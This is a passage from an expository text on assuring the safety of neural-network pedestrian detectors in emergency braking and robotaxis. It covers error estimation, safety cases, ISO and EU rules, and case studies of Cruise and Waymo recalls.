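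The framework suggests that an assessor might have some confidence that the first two parts are zero, and cites research on training methods that find the best possible weights. This seems too hopeful, because that research concerns error on the training images, whereas the estimation error concerns actual use. The Waterbirds results showed how much the two can differ.

Formal verification can bound the failure rate more directly. The framework illustrates this with inputs that lie on a line, all equally probable in use. Engineers prove that the network gives the same label throughout a small region around each correctly labelled input. If these regions cover all but 1/100,000 of the line, the probability of error is at most 1 in 100,000. The proof may be wrong, or a region may contain inputs with a different correct label, so the assessor might have 80 per cent confidence in this bound instead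 of 100. Experts must judge how much confidence to subtract, which the framework describes as an open problem. The problem is serious, given the mistakes that verification tools made in the 2026 competition.

### Dividing the inputs into cells

A region in which the network makes a few mistakes contributes nothing to that bound, even if it is nearly safe. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues proposed a method that uses such regions too. It divides the whole input space into small cells, measures how often the network is wrong within each cell, and weights the results by how often the cells occur in use:

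failure probability = sum over all cells of (probability of the cell in use × share of the cell that the network gets wrong)

For example, suppose one cell accounts for 2 per cent of demands and the network mislabels one in 1,000 of the inputs in it. That cell adds 0.00002 to the total. A second cell accounts for only 0.01 per cent of demands, but it adds more, 0.00005, because the network mislabels half the inputs in it. The method therefore turns measurements of local robustness into an estimate of generalisation error, and shows engineers which cells to improve first.

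Dividing the input space into cells and testing each one is practical for a network with few inputs. Dividing each of the five inputs of an aircraft collision network into ten intervals gives 100,000 cells, and a computer can test many points in each. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so the same division gives 10 to the power of 3,072 cells. Sun and colleagues had already rejected a plan to run one test in each cell because there would be too many cells.

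Most of those cells contain only visual noise, but ignoring them does not solve the problem. Goldman and Tsotsos give 10^400 as a very conservative minimum for the number of different images a 1,200 by 1,200 pixel camera could take. If each image had its own cell, a billion test images would reach at most one cell in 10^391. Nearly every cell would have no examples in the recordings, so its probability would have to come from an assumption about how similar images are distributed.

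Larger cells would reduce the number, but the method needs every input in a cell to have the same correct label. The cells must therefore be small enough to separate the image of the woman in the grey coat at dusk from the almost identical image without her, which needs a different label. Sampling within a cell may also give an error rate very different from the rate on real images because, as in a norm ball, hardly any of the points are images that a camera would produce.

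Engineers can avoid such large numbers of cells by dividing up a shorter description of the scene instead of its pixels. If a generator network draws a street from five numbers, such as the distance to a pedestrian and the brightness, dividing up those numbers again gives 100,000 cells. But the estimate then covers only scenes that the generator can draw. If its designers did not include reflective clothing, no cell would contain the mannequin in the running jacket for which the Honda never slowed down.

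## How do the four categories organise assurance work?

A test result or proof helps an assessor only once someone has connected it to a way the car could hurt a person. The four categories are one way to make that connection. Engineers also organise evidence by the stage of development that produced it, the cause of the hazard, and the standard or legal requirement it addresses, so a manufacturer usually has to fit the same results into several schemes.

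### From a hazard to a remaining doubt

The National Academies divide a functional safety assessment into three basic steps: identify the hazards and their causes, evaluate how likely and how serious they are, and develop mitigations. The four categories are most useful in the first step, as a checklist of causes. Emergency braking has two hazards, so the list gives an engineer eight questions to ask. Possible answers are:

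| | Car does not brake for a pedestrian | Car brakes hard for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Sensor noise removes a woman's mark as she steps off the kerb | Sensor noise lifts the score of a shadow above the threshold |
| Generalisation | The detector misses people in rain at night | In a new city, the detector marks life-size figures on advertisements |
| Understanding | The detector misses a child who is not on a crosswalk | The detector marks a person on an empty crosswalk |
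| Interaction | The tracker discards marks that flicker | The tracker turns a few brief false marks into a path |

Each answer leads to a requirement, which determines what evidence the engineers need. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h on a wet road needs 32.4 metres to respond and stop. For the detector that misses people in rain at night, the engineers might therefore require it to mark at least 999 in 1,000 visible pedestrians by the time they are 33 metres away. To claim this with 95 per cent confidence, they need 2,995 independent encounters in rain at night without a miss. They must also check the requirement against the other hazard, since a detector that finds more people in the rain may also mark more reflections.

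Suppose the detector passes this test in three cities, but only a handful of the pedestrians wore reflective clothing. The engineers should record this gap next to the result, so that someone can test such clothing separately or look out for it once the cars are on the road. Otherwise, a later reader would see 2,995 successes and might assume that they covered every kind of clothing.

### A safety case for emergency braking

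Goal-structuring notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, is a way of drawing a safety case as a tree. Rectangles contain goals (claims), parallelograms contain strategies (explanations of how smaller claims support a larger one), and circles contain solutions (pieces of evidence). Two other symbols show the context of a claim and the assumptions behind the argument.

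A small tree for the pedestrian detector might start like this:

- Goal G1: The detector does not create an unacceptable risk on city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day or night, in dry weather or rain.
- Context: The hazards are failing to brake for a pedestrian and braking hard for nothing.
- Strategy: Argue separately about each of the four risks.

The four branches below the strategy are:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption that would defeat it if false |
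|---|---|---|
| G2, robustness: noise, dirt and changes in light do not remove or create marks for long enough to affect braking | Proofs for simulated fog and darkness, and tests on degraded video | The simulated changes resemble those on real streets |
| G3, generalisation: in each stated condition, the detector misses at most 1 in 1,000 visible pedestrians and meets a separate limit on false marks | About 3,000 independent encounters in each condition without a miss, and hours of driving past empty kerbs | Customers will meet the same mix of people and streets within each condition |
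| G4, understanding: the detector finds people by their own appearance and not by their surroundings | Images with the crosswalk painted out, and 1,000 images of people between parked cars | The engineers have thought of every shortcut that matters |
| G5, interaction: if the detector marks a pedestrian from 33 metres away, the car stops in time, and it ignores brief false marks | A proof about the tracker and controller, and track tests with mannequins | The system responds within 0.6 seconds, and the brakes reach 4 m/s² on every wet road |

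The assumption about the brakes shows how a claim can fail while its evidence remains correct. Suppose worn tyres and wet leaves limit braking to 3 m/s². The detector marks a pedestrian from 33 metres away, as the contract requires, and the tracker and controller behave exactly as in the proof. The car needs 40.5 metres to stop, so it hits her at about 24 km/h. Someone must have written the assumption down for the manufacturer to choose between requiring detection from further away, reducing the speed limit and accepting the remaining risk.

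The assumption about shortcuts (G4) is the weakest of the four, because nobody can test whether the engineers have thought of every shortcut. It matters less if the sample under G3 is random, so it mainly protects against a bad sample, such as one from test drives on streets with crosswalks everywhere.

The notation has no rule for combining doubts. Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent confident in each of the four sub-claims. If her doubts are independent, her confidence that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent, which leaves a doubt of almost one in five about the top claim. However the doubts are related, her confidence can't be lower than 80 per cent, because four doubts of 5 per cent add up to at most 20 per cent. She also has to believe the strategy itself, which works only if the four risks include every way the detector can contribute to the two hazards.

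In *Towards a Safety Argument for Autonomous Systems that Use Machine Learning*, Allsopp, Smith and colleagues (2019) examined which kinds of safety argument engineers can and cannot make about such systems. They deliberately studied generic arguments instead of building one for a specific system. The tree above is also generic until a manufacturer replaces "about 3,000 encounters" with the results of actual drives.

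Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that when we need very high confidence in a system, testing alone is not enough, and engineers must also thoroughly understand its internal design and operation. Nobody understands a large network that well. One answer is to rely on a simpler controller in reserve. This would make G5 much more important than the other three branches of the tree, but the monitor that switches to that controller would still need its own way of finding pedestrians.

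### The causal chain in ISO 21448

The tree leaves out ordinary malfunctions, such as a dead camera or a broken wire. Car manufacturers deal with those under ISO 26262, a standard for electrical and electronic systems that takes for granted that the car would be safe if everything worked as designed. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned. In it, ISO (2022), the International Organization for Standardization, sets out a chain of cause and effect:

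1. A component has a *functional insufficiency*. Either its specification leaves something out or its technical capability is too limited.
2. A *triggering condition*, meaning a specific condition of the traffic scenario, activates the insufficiency.
3. The component produces an inadequate output.
4. Alone or together with inadequate outputs from other components, this causes *hazardous behaviour* of the whole vehicle.
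5. Someone comes to harm if the situation puts them in danger and nobody gains control in time.

ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The functional insufficiency is the system's inaccurate perception. The triggering condition is whatever made it misread that sign, such as the angle or the light.

Robustness, generalisation and understanding risks all enter the chain at the first step, as insufficiencies of the detector, but different conditions trigger them. If the detector is too sensitive to small changes, the trigger is a burst of noise. If it was trained on too few rainy scenes, the trigger is a wet night. If it relies on crosswalk stripes to detect people, the trigger is a person away from a crosswalk or a crosswalk with nobody on it.

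A triggering condition alone does not identify the risk, because rain at night can add noise to the image, make the whole scene unfamiliar and hide the stripes. The chain also separates two versions of the generalisation failure. If the manufacturer's instructions for collecting data did not cover rain, the specification was insufficient and engineers have to correct it. If the instructions required data collected in rain and the network still misses people in it, the network's performance is insufficient, and more careful instructions won't help.

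Shortcuts fit the chain rather well. ISO calls an insufficiency "potential" until someone has established that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour. An engineer who finds a feature for stripes inside the detector has found a potential insufficiency. She then has to look for a realistic scene in which relying on the stripes makes the car miss a person or brake unnecessarily. If no such scene exists within the operational design domain, the shortcut is not a functional insufficiency under this definition.

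Interaction risk usually enters at the fourth step. When the detector's marks flicker and the tracker discards them, neither component alone would have stopped the car from braking. ISO calls this a multiple-point functional insufficiency.

People can affect the chain in two places. In direct misuse, the driver helps to cause the hazardous behaviour, for example by switching on a highway function in a city, where it does not respond to a stop sign. In indirect misuse, the driver does not cause the behaviour but is less able to prevent the harm, for example because they fell asleep when the system required supervision. The operator in Tempe, who was watching a television show, is closest to indirect misuse. The software would have discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions even if she had been watching the road, but her inattention removed the last chance to brake in time.

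ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, so robustness risk is divided between two standards. If dirt on the lens hides a pedestrian, the failure falls under ISO 21448, but a pattern printed on a coat to fool the detector falls under ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, even though the weakness in the network may be the same.

### Rating safety and security together

The two kinds of assessment also rate risks differently. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by its severity, by how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm (exposure) and by how easily the driver can prevent that harm (controllability). The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D, where D requires the strictest measures. Hazards below level A need only ordinary quality management. A cybersecurity assessment instead rates an attack by its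 impact and feasibility. It has no direct counterpart to exposure, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for a dangerous situation to arise by chance.

A low ISO 26262 rating can be misleading for a neural network. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) warns that a component that needs only quality management under that standard can still cause the kind of hazard ISO 21448 covers. For example, engineers might give a low rating to a failure of emergency braking to activate, because the driver can still brake. The rating determines how carefully they guard against malfunctions, but it is not evidence that the detector can find people in the dark.

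Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, ran five weaknesses of neural networks through both assessments. They took the five from an earlier paper by Sämann and colleagues: lack of generalisation, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness. Efficiency concerns the time and hardware a network needs, while an implausible output is one that breaks physical laws or common sense, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air. They assumed a car that drives itself at least part of the time, with separate modules for perception, planning and control. Their method has six steps:

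1. Define the system, in this case a network that receives camera images and passes a list of objects or a labelled image to the planning module.
2. Work out how each weakness could disrupt the system's function, and list the assets that an attacker might target. They considered six assets and kept three: the sensor data, the network's behaviour and its outputs.
3. Identify hazards for the safety assessment and threat scenarios for the security assessment.
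4. Assess the severity, exposure and controllability of each hazard, and the impact and feasibility of each threat.
5. Combine these ratings into a safety integrity level for each hazard and a risk level for each threat.
6. Set a safety goal for each hazard, and decide whether to reduce or accept each security risk.

The table gives the hazard they identified for each weakness and the risk levels of the nine threat scenarios.

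| Weakness | Hazard | Security risk |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The car hits something that the network did not detect in unfamiliar conditions | High in both scenarios |
| Efficiency | The car brakes or steers too late | Medium in one, low in one |
| Explainability | Engineers cannot validate or debug the network, so faults stay hidden | Medium |
| Plausibility | A false obstacle causes a wrong manoeuvre | Medium |
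| Robustness | A crafted input causes a crash or a missed detection | High in all three scenarios |

In one of the robustness scenarios, an attacker puts a sticker on a vehicle, and the network identifies the road as empty. Pavlitska and colleagues rated the impact as high because the car might crash, but the feasibility as only medium because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle. They combined these ratings into a high overall risk and proposed remedies including adversarial training.

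The two assessments differ most clearly on plausibility. Pavlitska and colleagues considered its effect on safety relatively low because they thought a driver might regain control after a false obstacle, but not after a late output, a hidden fault or an attack on robustness. They saw a greater security risk because an attacker could insert an object that makes no sense in the scene but looks convincing enough to avoid triggering the usual safety responses. They still rated the security risk only medium, since a monitor could detect such objects.

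Explainability also matters differently for safety and security. A lack of it does not directly make the car do anything dangerous, but it limits what engineers can validate and makes a stealthy attack harder to trace. The two assessments led to different decisions about efficiency. The safety goal requires perception results to arrive within a safety-critical deadline. In the security assessment, Pavlitska and colleagues accepted the risk of delayed outputs, the only one of the nine risks they accepted, as long as someone monitors it. They rated its feasibility for an attacker as low because they saw the delay as an internal issue. A manufacturer that read only the security table might therefore give too little attention to delays that occur without any attacker.

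The ratings are the judgement of three researchers, who acknowledge this and suggest that later work could use incident data or a wider group of experts. Some of the agreement between the assessments also comes from the way they set up the problem. They define the safety hazard for robustness as an attack, so they do not rate sensor noise or dirt on the lens separately. They set aside the training pipeline as an asset that network weaknesses do not directly affect, yet the scenario they rated easiest to carry out was an attacker uploading manipulated images into the training data.

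The results don't transfer directly to emergency braking either. In a car that drives itself, nobody may be ready to brake when an output arrives late. With emergency braking, the driver is supposed to be in control, which would probably make missed detections more controllable. Having a driver in control would not help much with sudden unnecessary braking, because the driver of the lorry behind has no control over the car in front.

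### Evidence by stage of development

Safety engineers at the University of York organise evidence by when developers produce it. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides development into data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment, and lists the properties an assessor should look for at each stage. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which York researchers published in 2021, adds two earlier stages. The first defines the learned component's purpose and the safety requirements the wider system places on it, and the second turns these into requirements for the component itself. Each of the six stages produces evidence and part of the safety argument in goal-structuring notation.

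AMLAS does not sort evidence by the four risks, but the two schemes can be crossed. The entries in this table are examples for the pedestrian detector:

| AMLAS stage | Robustness | Generalisation | Understanding | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Decide whether attacks count | List streets, weather and light | List the usual surroundings of pedestrians | Describe the tracker, brakes and driver |
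| Requirements | Set the changes to withstand | Set a miss rate for each condition | Require detection without stripes | Require marks from 33 metres away |
| Data | Add noisy and blurred images | Collect images of rain at night | Collect people away from crosswalks | Collect video as well as single images |
| Learning | Train on altered images | Start from a pretrained model | Train for the worst group | Penalise flickering marks |
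| Verification | Prove or attack small changes | Test on a new random sample | Paint out the stripes | Simulate the whole braking system |
| Deployment | Check for dirt on the lens | Watch for unfamiliar images | Repeat the edits after retraining | Test the finished car on a track |

The rows suit the way companies work, since each stage has a team and produces documents that someone can approve. The columns help an assessor notice gaps between the teams. Suppose the data team collects thousands of images of people away from crosswalks, but nearly all the verification team's test images show crosswalks. Both teams may have met their targets. Only someone who follows the understanding column from top to bottom will see that nobody has checked whether the extra images had the intended effect.

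Development also rarely follows the table from top to bottom. Ashmore and colleagues describe how engineers return to change the data or the training when a model fails verification. Ashmore and colleagues also require the verification set to be independent of the training data, and allow it to contain examples chosen for a particular purpose, such as people between parked cars. If the engineers add the failed images to the training data, the verification team needs new images. A change intended to improve one column can also affect the others. For example, adversarial training may improve robustness but increase the miss rate on ordinary images, so the engineers have to repeat the generalisation tests.

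A third way to organise the evidence is by specific problems with networks. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch, 2023) lists such problems as "safety concerns" and aligns the list with ISO 21448. This approach is closer to the causes of failures than AMLAS is, and more specific than the four categories.

### What the standards and laws ask for

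*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 papers and reported that no released standard specifically addressed the certification of machine learning. It also noted that the version of ISO 21448 available at the time had no strict criteria for adversarial examples or unfamiliar inputs.

The car industry now has a more specific document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It was published in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full international standard. By June 2026, ISO listed it as due for revision. It covers inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI components in production vehicles. It concentrates on machine learning but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks.

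ISO divides the document into chapters on safety requirements, data, verification and measures during operation, among others. These resemble the AMLAS stages more than the four risks. A separate chapter covers the assurance argument, including categories of evidence and the roles of numerical targets and qualitative arguments. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, the specification directly addresses robustness, generalisation and explainability. It covers parts of interaction risk under integration and misuse prevention. The chapter on operation also covers retraining and renewed approval.

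Aviation's rules for AI are still at the proposal stage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened its first consultation on AI in November 2025 with NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and expects to maintain the current level of safety. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In September 2026, EASA (2026) presented the first proposal to a conference of aviation authorities, together with a proposed version of a guidance paper.

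EASA's framework has four building blocks: trustworthiness analysis, AI assurance, human factors and mitigation of remaining safety risks. These do not correspond to the four risks. Applicants must define an operational design domain for the learned component, which tests of generalisation can use as a reference. The human factors block covers much of interaction risk. Bailey quotes the agency's aim of systems that are "both technically reliable and operationally understandable". The second part requires outputs that pilots and controllers can make sense of, and a network could produce these while relying on the wrong features.

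Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. These terms do not match the four categories. The article treats errors that arise when a system interacts with people or other systems as a matter of robustness, whereas here they are interaction risk. It covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity. Its closest term to generalisation is accuracy, and the article does not require a system to use the right features. Articles 13 and 14 require enough transparency and human oversight for people to interpret a system's output, but this again concerns explainability.

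An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed these duties. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment had entered into force that month, and that the duties for high-risk systems would apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, such as those for medical devices.

The Act leaves cars and aircraft to their own laws, so neither date determines when Article 15 will apply to emergency braking in cars. The European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new technical rules under those laws. EASA's proposal is an early example, written in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15. For cars, the requirements would come through future rules on vehicle approval.

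The table shows where each text asks for evidence that bears on the four risks. None of them uses the fourfold list.

| Text | Robustness | Generalisation | Understanding | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Sensor variations, but not attacks | Varied conditions and unknown scenarios | Only where it can cause hazardous behaviour | Other vehicle functions, displays and misuse |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes | Yes, including requirements for data | Mainly as explainability | Integration and misuse |
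| EASA's proposals | Under AI assurance | Under AI assurance, within a defined domain | Mainly as explainability | Under human factors |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Mainly under cybersecurity | As accuracy | No | Under robustness |

Understanding risk has the weakest support in these texts. Explainability is easier to ask for, because a manufacturer can submit attribution maps or a written explanation and an assessor can check that they exist. To show that a detector does not depend on crosswalks, someone has to suspect that it might, edit the images and measure the change. A manufacturer could probably supply accuracy figures, robustness tests and clear instructions for drivers without doing any of this, so an assessor who wants such evidence may have to ask for it specifically.

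## Do the four categories cover the failures that occur?

A manufacturer could collect evidence for all four categories and still overlook a cause of harm if the list is incomplete. Recent accidents and recalls provide a test of the list, because the investigators described them without using these categories. An engineer can try to sort each case, note what doesn't fit, and ask whether the sorting adds anything to the official findings.

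### A collision in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman in a crosswalk, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and had nobody on board. It hit her, ran over her and stopped, then moved forward another six metres with her underneath. Cruise commissioned investigations from a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both investigations.

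| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The woman crosses the taxi's lane. The software predicts that she will be clear in time, and the taxi speeds up from 9 to 22 km/h |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and the other car meet, but the software does not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The other car hits her |
| −2.0 | The taxi's software loses track of her, then recognises her only now and then |
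| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.41 | A collision checker predicts an impact |
| −0.25 | The software sends commands to steer and brake |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h, and the software classifies this as a side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, reaching 12 km/h |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

Exponent identified no failure of hardware or software, so this is the kind of accident the four categories should explain. In its summary of Exponent's findings, Cruise attributes the dragging to a misclassification of the impact. A map error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the taxi was already in the outermost lane. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Cruise explained that its taxis pulled over after some collisions and stayed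 still after others, depending on where the impact was, who was involved and how severe it seemed. Cruise recalled the software of 950 vehicles and stated that a taxi with the update would have stayed still.

The dragging fits interaction risk. The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian* quotes Exponent's finding that just before impact the lidar sensors detected only the woman's raised leg. The collision detection system therefore had poor information about her position and misclassified the impact. The taxi then made a manoeuvre that might have made sense after a side impact. Remote assistants connected within five seconds of the collision, but they could not prevent the manoeuvre because the taxi had started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped.

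The lost track is harder to classify. It may be a generalisation failure, since few training images can have shown a person thrown across a car. It may also be a robustness failure, since the software recognised her in some images but not in others. Engineers could replay the recording with slight changes to see whether the track comes back. Koopman notes that the public version of Exponent's report is heavily redacted in places, so outsiders may be unable to settle the question.

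The taxi's acceleration towards the woman doesn't fit any of the four categories. The network predicted that she would leave the lane in time, and she did. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down or otherwise protect a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and that speeding up leaves less time to react to surprises. If there was a fault, it was in the requirements, which allowed the taxi to speed up towards a person when the network was confident that she would move out of the way.

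Sorting the events shows how narrow the recall was. It changed how the taxi responded after a collision, but not how the software tracked a falling person or how fast the taxi approached a pedestrian. NHTSA had opened its investigation to find out whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the case, Cruise identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, three of which caused injuries. NHTSA made no finding on whether the cars were careful enough, because Cruise had issued the recall and no longer had cars on the road.

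Koopman drew many of the same lessons from the timeline without a list of categories, so the list helps only a little in finding them. It is more useful for turning them into tests. Engineers asking about generalisation might check whether the software can track a dummy as it falls off a moving car, and those asking about interaction might check what the collision detection system receives when someone is lying against the bumper.

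### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

American drivers have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after media reports that a Waymo taxi had driven around one (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025). In an email the following month, an NHTSA official asked Waymo about a letter from the school district in Austin, Texas, that listed 19 such incidents (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo recalled the software in December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB, which is also investigating.

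In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes taxis that had stopped or were stopping for a bus, then moved off before it had turned off its lights or retracted its arm. The software had evidently responded to the bus at first, so this was not a simple failure to detect it. Waymo's description is compatible with all four risks:

- **Robustness:** The lights flash, so some images show them dark. Software that relies too much on single images might treat them as switched off.
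- **Generalisation:** Waymo's tests may have included few buses like the ones in Austin, or few that stopped for a long time.
- **Understanding:** A network might have learned to rely on the traffic around the bus, which usually starts moving when the lights go off.
- **Interaction:** A rule for another situation might override the rule for school buses.

Some evidence supports the last explanation. Directly after describing the defect, Waymo says it designed its system to avoid holding up priority vehicles. This suggests that a feature meant to keep the taxis out of the way may have made them leave too early, but it doesn't rule out the other explanations. Engineers could test each one separately, for example by replaying a recording with the lights on in every image or by switching off the rule about priority vehicles.

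The four categories add more here than in the Cruise case because they suggest how a software update could fail. Correcting a rule about priority vehicles would not fix a network that misreads flashing lights. Waymo updated its software on 17 November 2025 and said it believed the taxis now performed better than human drivers around school buses. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district counted five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had made updates.

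NHTSA began to examine in November 2026 whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the update, according to The Machine Record's online registry entry *NHTSA opened a recall query*. This is weaker evidence against the update than it seems, because the period after the update was about four times as long as the period before it. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* dates the first affected software release to 20 August 2025, 89 days before the update, and NHTSA opened the new inquiry 354 days after the update. If incidents had continued at the same rate, about 80 per cent of them would have happened after the update. If only slightly more than half did, the rate fell by almost three-quarters.

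That calculation doesn't account for school holidays, changes in the number of taxis, or the chance that people report incidents more readily once they have heard about the problem. The update didn't eliminate the failure, but to measure the update's effect, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the taxis encountered in each period.

### Flooded roads, closed lanes and a hidden child

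Waymo's taxis also responded badly to something they had detected, which led to a recall in May 2026. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that, on faster roads, the taxis could detect standing water and slow down but still fail to stop. An empty taxi had driven into a flooded section of road in April. The software might have estimated the water's depth incorrectly, which would be a failure to generalise, or its rules might have allowed driving slowly through any flood. Waymo's immediate response was to restrict where the taxis could drive in bad weather, which reduces the risk under either explanation.

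Waymo's taxis also drove into closed construction zones on freeways. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) counts 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco, and 3,871 recalled vehicles. In November 2026, California barred the taxis from its freeways. Days later, Waymo issued two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for places where people direct traffic by hand (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, California officials said that one taxi had tried to pass a police car that was deliberately slowing traffic.

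These cases could be failures to generalise, because cones and police officers can close a lane in countless ways. They could also be interaction failures, if the cameras detected the closure but the software followed a map that showed the lane as open. The recall descriptions don't show which explanation is correct, and each calls for a different repair.

A collision in January 2026 may not have involved a network failure. NHTSA (2026) describes how a child ran across a street in Santa Monica from behind a double-parked SUV, and a Waymo taxi hit the child. Waymo reported minor injuries and said the taxi had braked from 17 mph to below 6 mph (27 to below 10 km/h). The detector may have found the child as soon as it could. One could still ask whether 27 km/h was too fast near a school when children were arriving and parked cars were blocking the view, which is again a question about what the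 manufacturer required of the car.

In the school bus and flooded road cases, and when the Cruise taxi first approached the woman, the software detected what mattered but the car responded badly. The four categories do little to explain such failures, except that one component may have misused another's output. Recalls may make these failures seem more common than they are, because manufacturers describe what the car did and rarely what happened inside a network.

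### Three rival lists

Other researchers have divided the problems differently. The five weaknesses that Pavlitska and colleagues rated (generalisation, robustness, explainability, plausibility and efficiency) come from a list that Sämann and colleagues published in 2020. Sämann and colleagues drew up the list by considering what happens when the input changes, how the network works inside, what it outputs and how much hardware it needs, and they claimed that the list was comprehensive.

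Abrecht and colleagues instead ask where a weakness comes from. They list fourteen concerns about networks that help automated vehicles perceive their surroundings, in four groups:

- **The open world:** Engineers cannot fully specify the operational design domain, the data does not cover it all, and the world changes over time.
- **Data:** Test data leaks into development, labels are wrong, the data is biased, or it comes from a different camera or place than the car will use.
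- **The network:** Choices made during training have side effects, confidence is unreliable, small changes alter the output, and nobody can follow how the network works.
- **Evaluation:** The network does not do what its developers intended, average scores ignore how dangerous each error is, and nobody knows how the network handles rare cases.

An earlier version of the list had nine concerns. After feedback from engineers, Abrecht and colleagues split one broad concern, that the data is a poor approximation of the real world, into four. A main reason was that different people have to deal with each part. For example, a data team can replace images from the wrong camera, but it can't control whether people ride electric scooters, which many training datasets do not include.

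*Towards Certification of Deep Learning* (Huang, 2022) lists generalisation, uncertainty, robustness and five kinds of attack, followed by "etc". In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the training data. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a network give an output the attacker chose. Model stealing means copying a network by studying its answers. The other two attacks threaten privacy. Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, and model inversion reconstructs training data.

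| List | What it includes that the four leave out | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sämann and colleagues: five insufficiencies | Computing time and memory, physically impossible outputs, unreliable confidence | How outputs combine with other components and people |
| Abrecht and colleagues: fourteen concerns | Wrong labels, leaked test data, unreliable confidence, scores that ignore danger, a gap between intention and specification | Interaction as a separate concern, and deliberate corruption of data |
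| Huang: eight properties and "etc" | Unreliable confidence, poisoned data, backdoors, stolen models, attacks on privacy | Interaction, and reliance on wrong features |

Some of the extra entries do not matter for emergency braking. Membership inference may harm someone whose picture is in the training data, but it does not make a car miss a pedestrian. Model stealing could contribute indirectly, since an attacker could use a copy of the detector to design a misleading sticker. Other entries are consequences of the four risks. For example, overconfidence is an interaction risk because it matters for braking when a controller relies on the detector's confidence score. Engineers still need a specific test to measure it.

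Wrong labels are a more serious omission. If the people who label images often overlook wheelchair users, the detector will learn to overlook them too. A test labelled by the same people will count those misses as correct, so the generalisation score will look good. To find the problem, someone has to check the labels, and a list that mentions only generalisation may not prompt anyone to do that.

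None of the three lists has an entry for interaction. Abrecht and colleagues mention it when they say that unstable outputs cause difficulties for a tracker, and Sämann and colleagues distinguish a network's errors from failures of the whole system. A list that Abrecht and colleagues attribute to Schwalbe and colleagues is closest to the other three categories. Its entries are a network's black-box nature, simple performance issues, incorrect internal logic and instability. Incorrect internal logic corresponds to understanding risk, and black-box nature corresponds to a lack of explainability.

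### When one failure fits two categories

A detector that relies on crosswalk stripes to find people has an understanding fault, but engineers may first notice it as a generalisation failure, when the car enters a district with few crosswalks. Both descriptions are correct. Testing the detector on a random sample of images from that district would show how often it misses people, and painting out the stripes would show why. If engineers only took the sample, they might collect thousands of images of the new district without fixing the same fault on country roads.

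Some faults still belong to only one of the two categories. A detector may use the right features but fail in the dark because it was trained on few dark images. Another may rely on crosswalk stripes without ever failing, if every pedestrian it encounters uses a crosswalk.

Fog is harder to classify because researchers disagree about where weather belongs. Sämann and colleagues put changes in weather under generalisation but raindrops on the sensor under robustness. Abrecht and colleagues mention weather three times, under changes over time, mismatched data and sensitivity to small changes. Heavy fog can therefore count as a robustness problem, because it disturbs a familiar image, or as a generalisation problem, because it is an unfamiliar situation.

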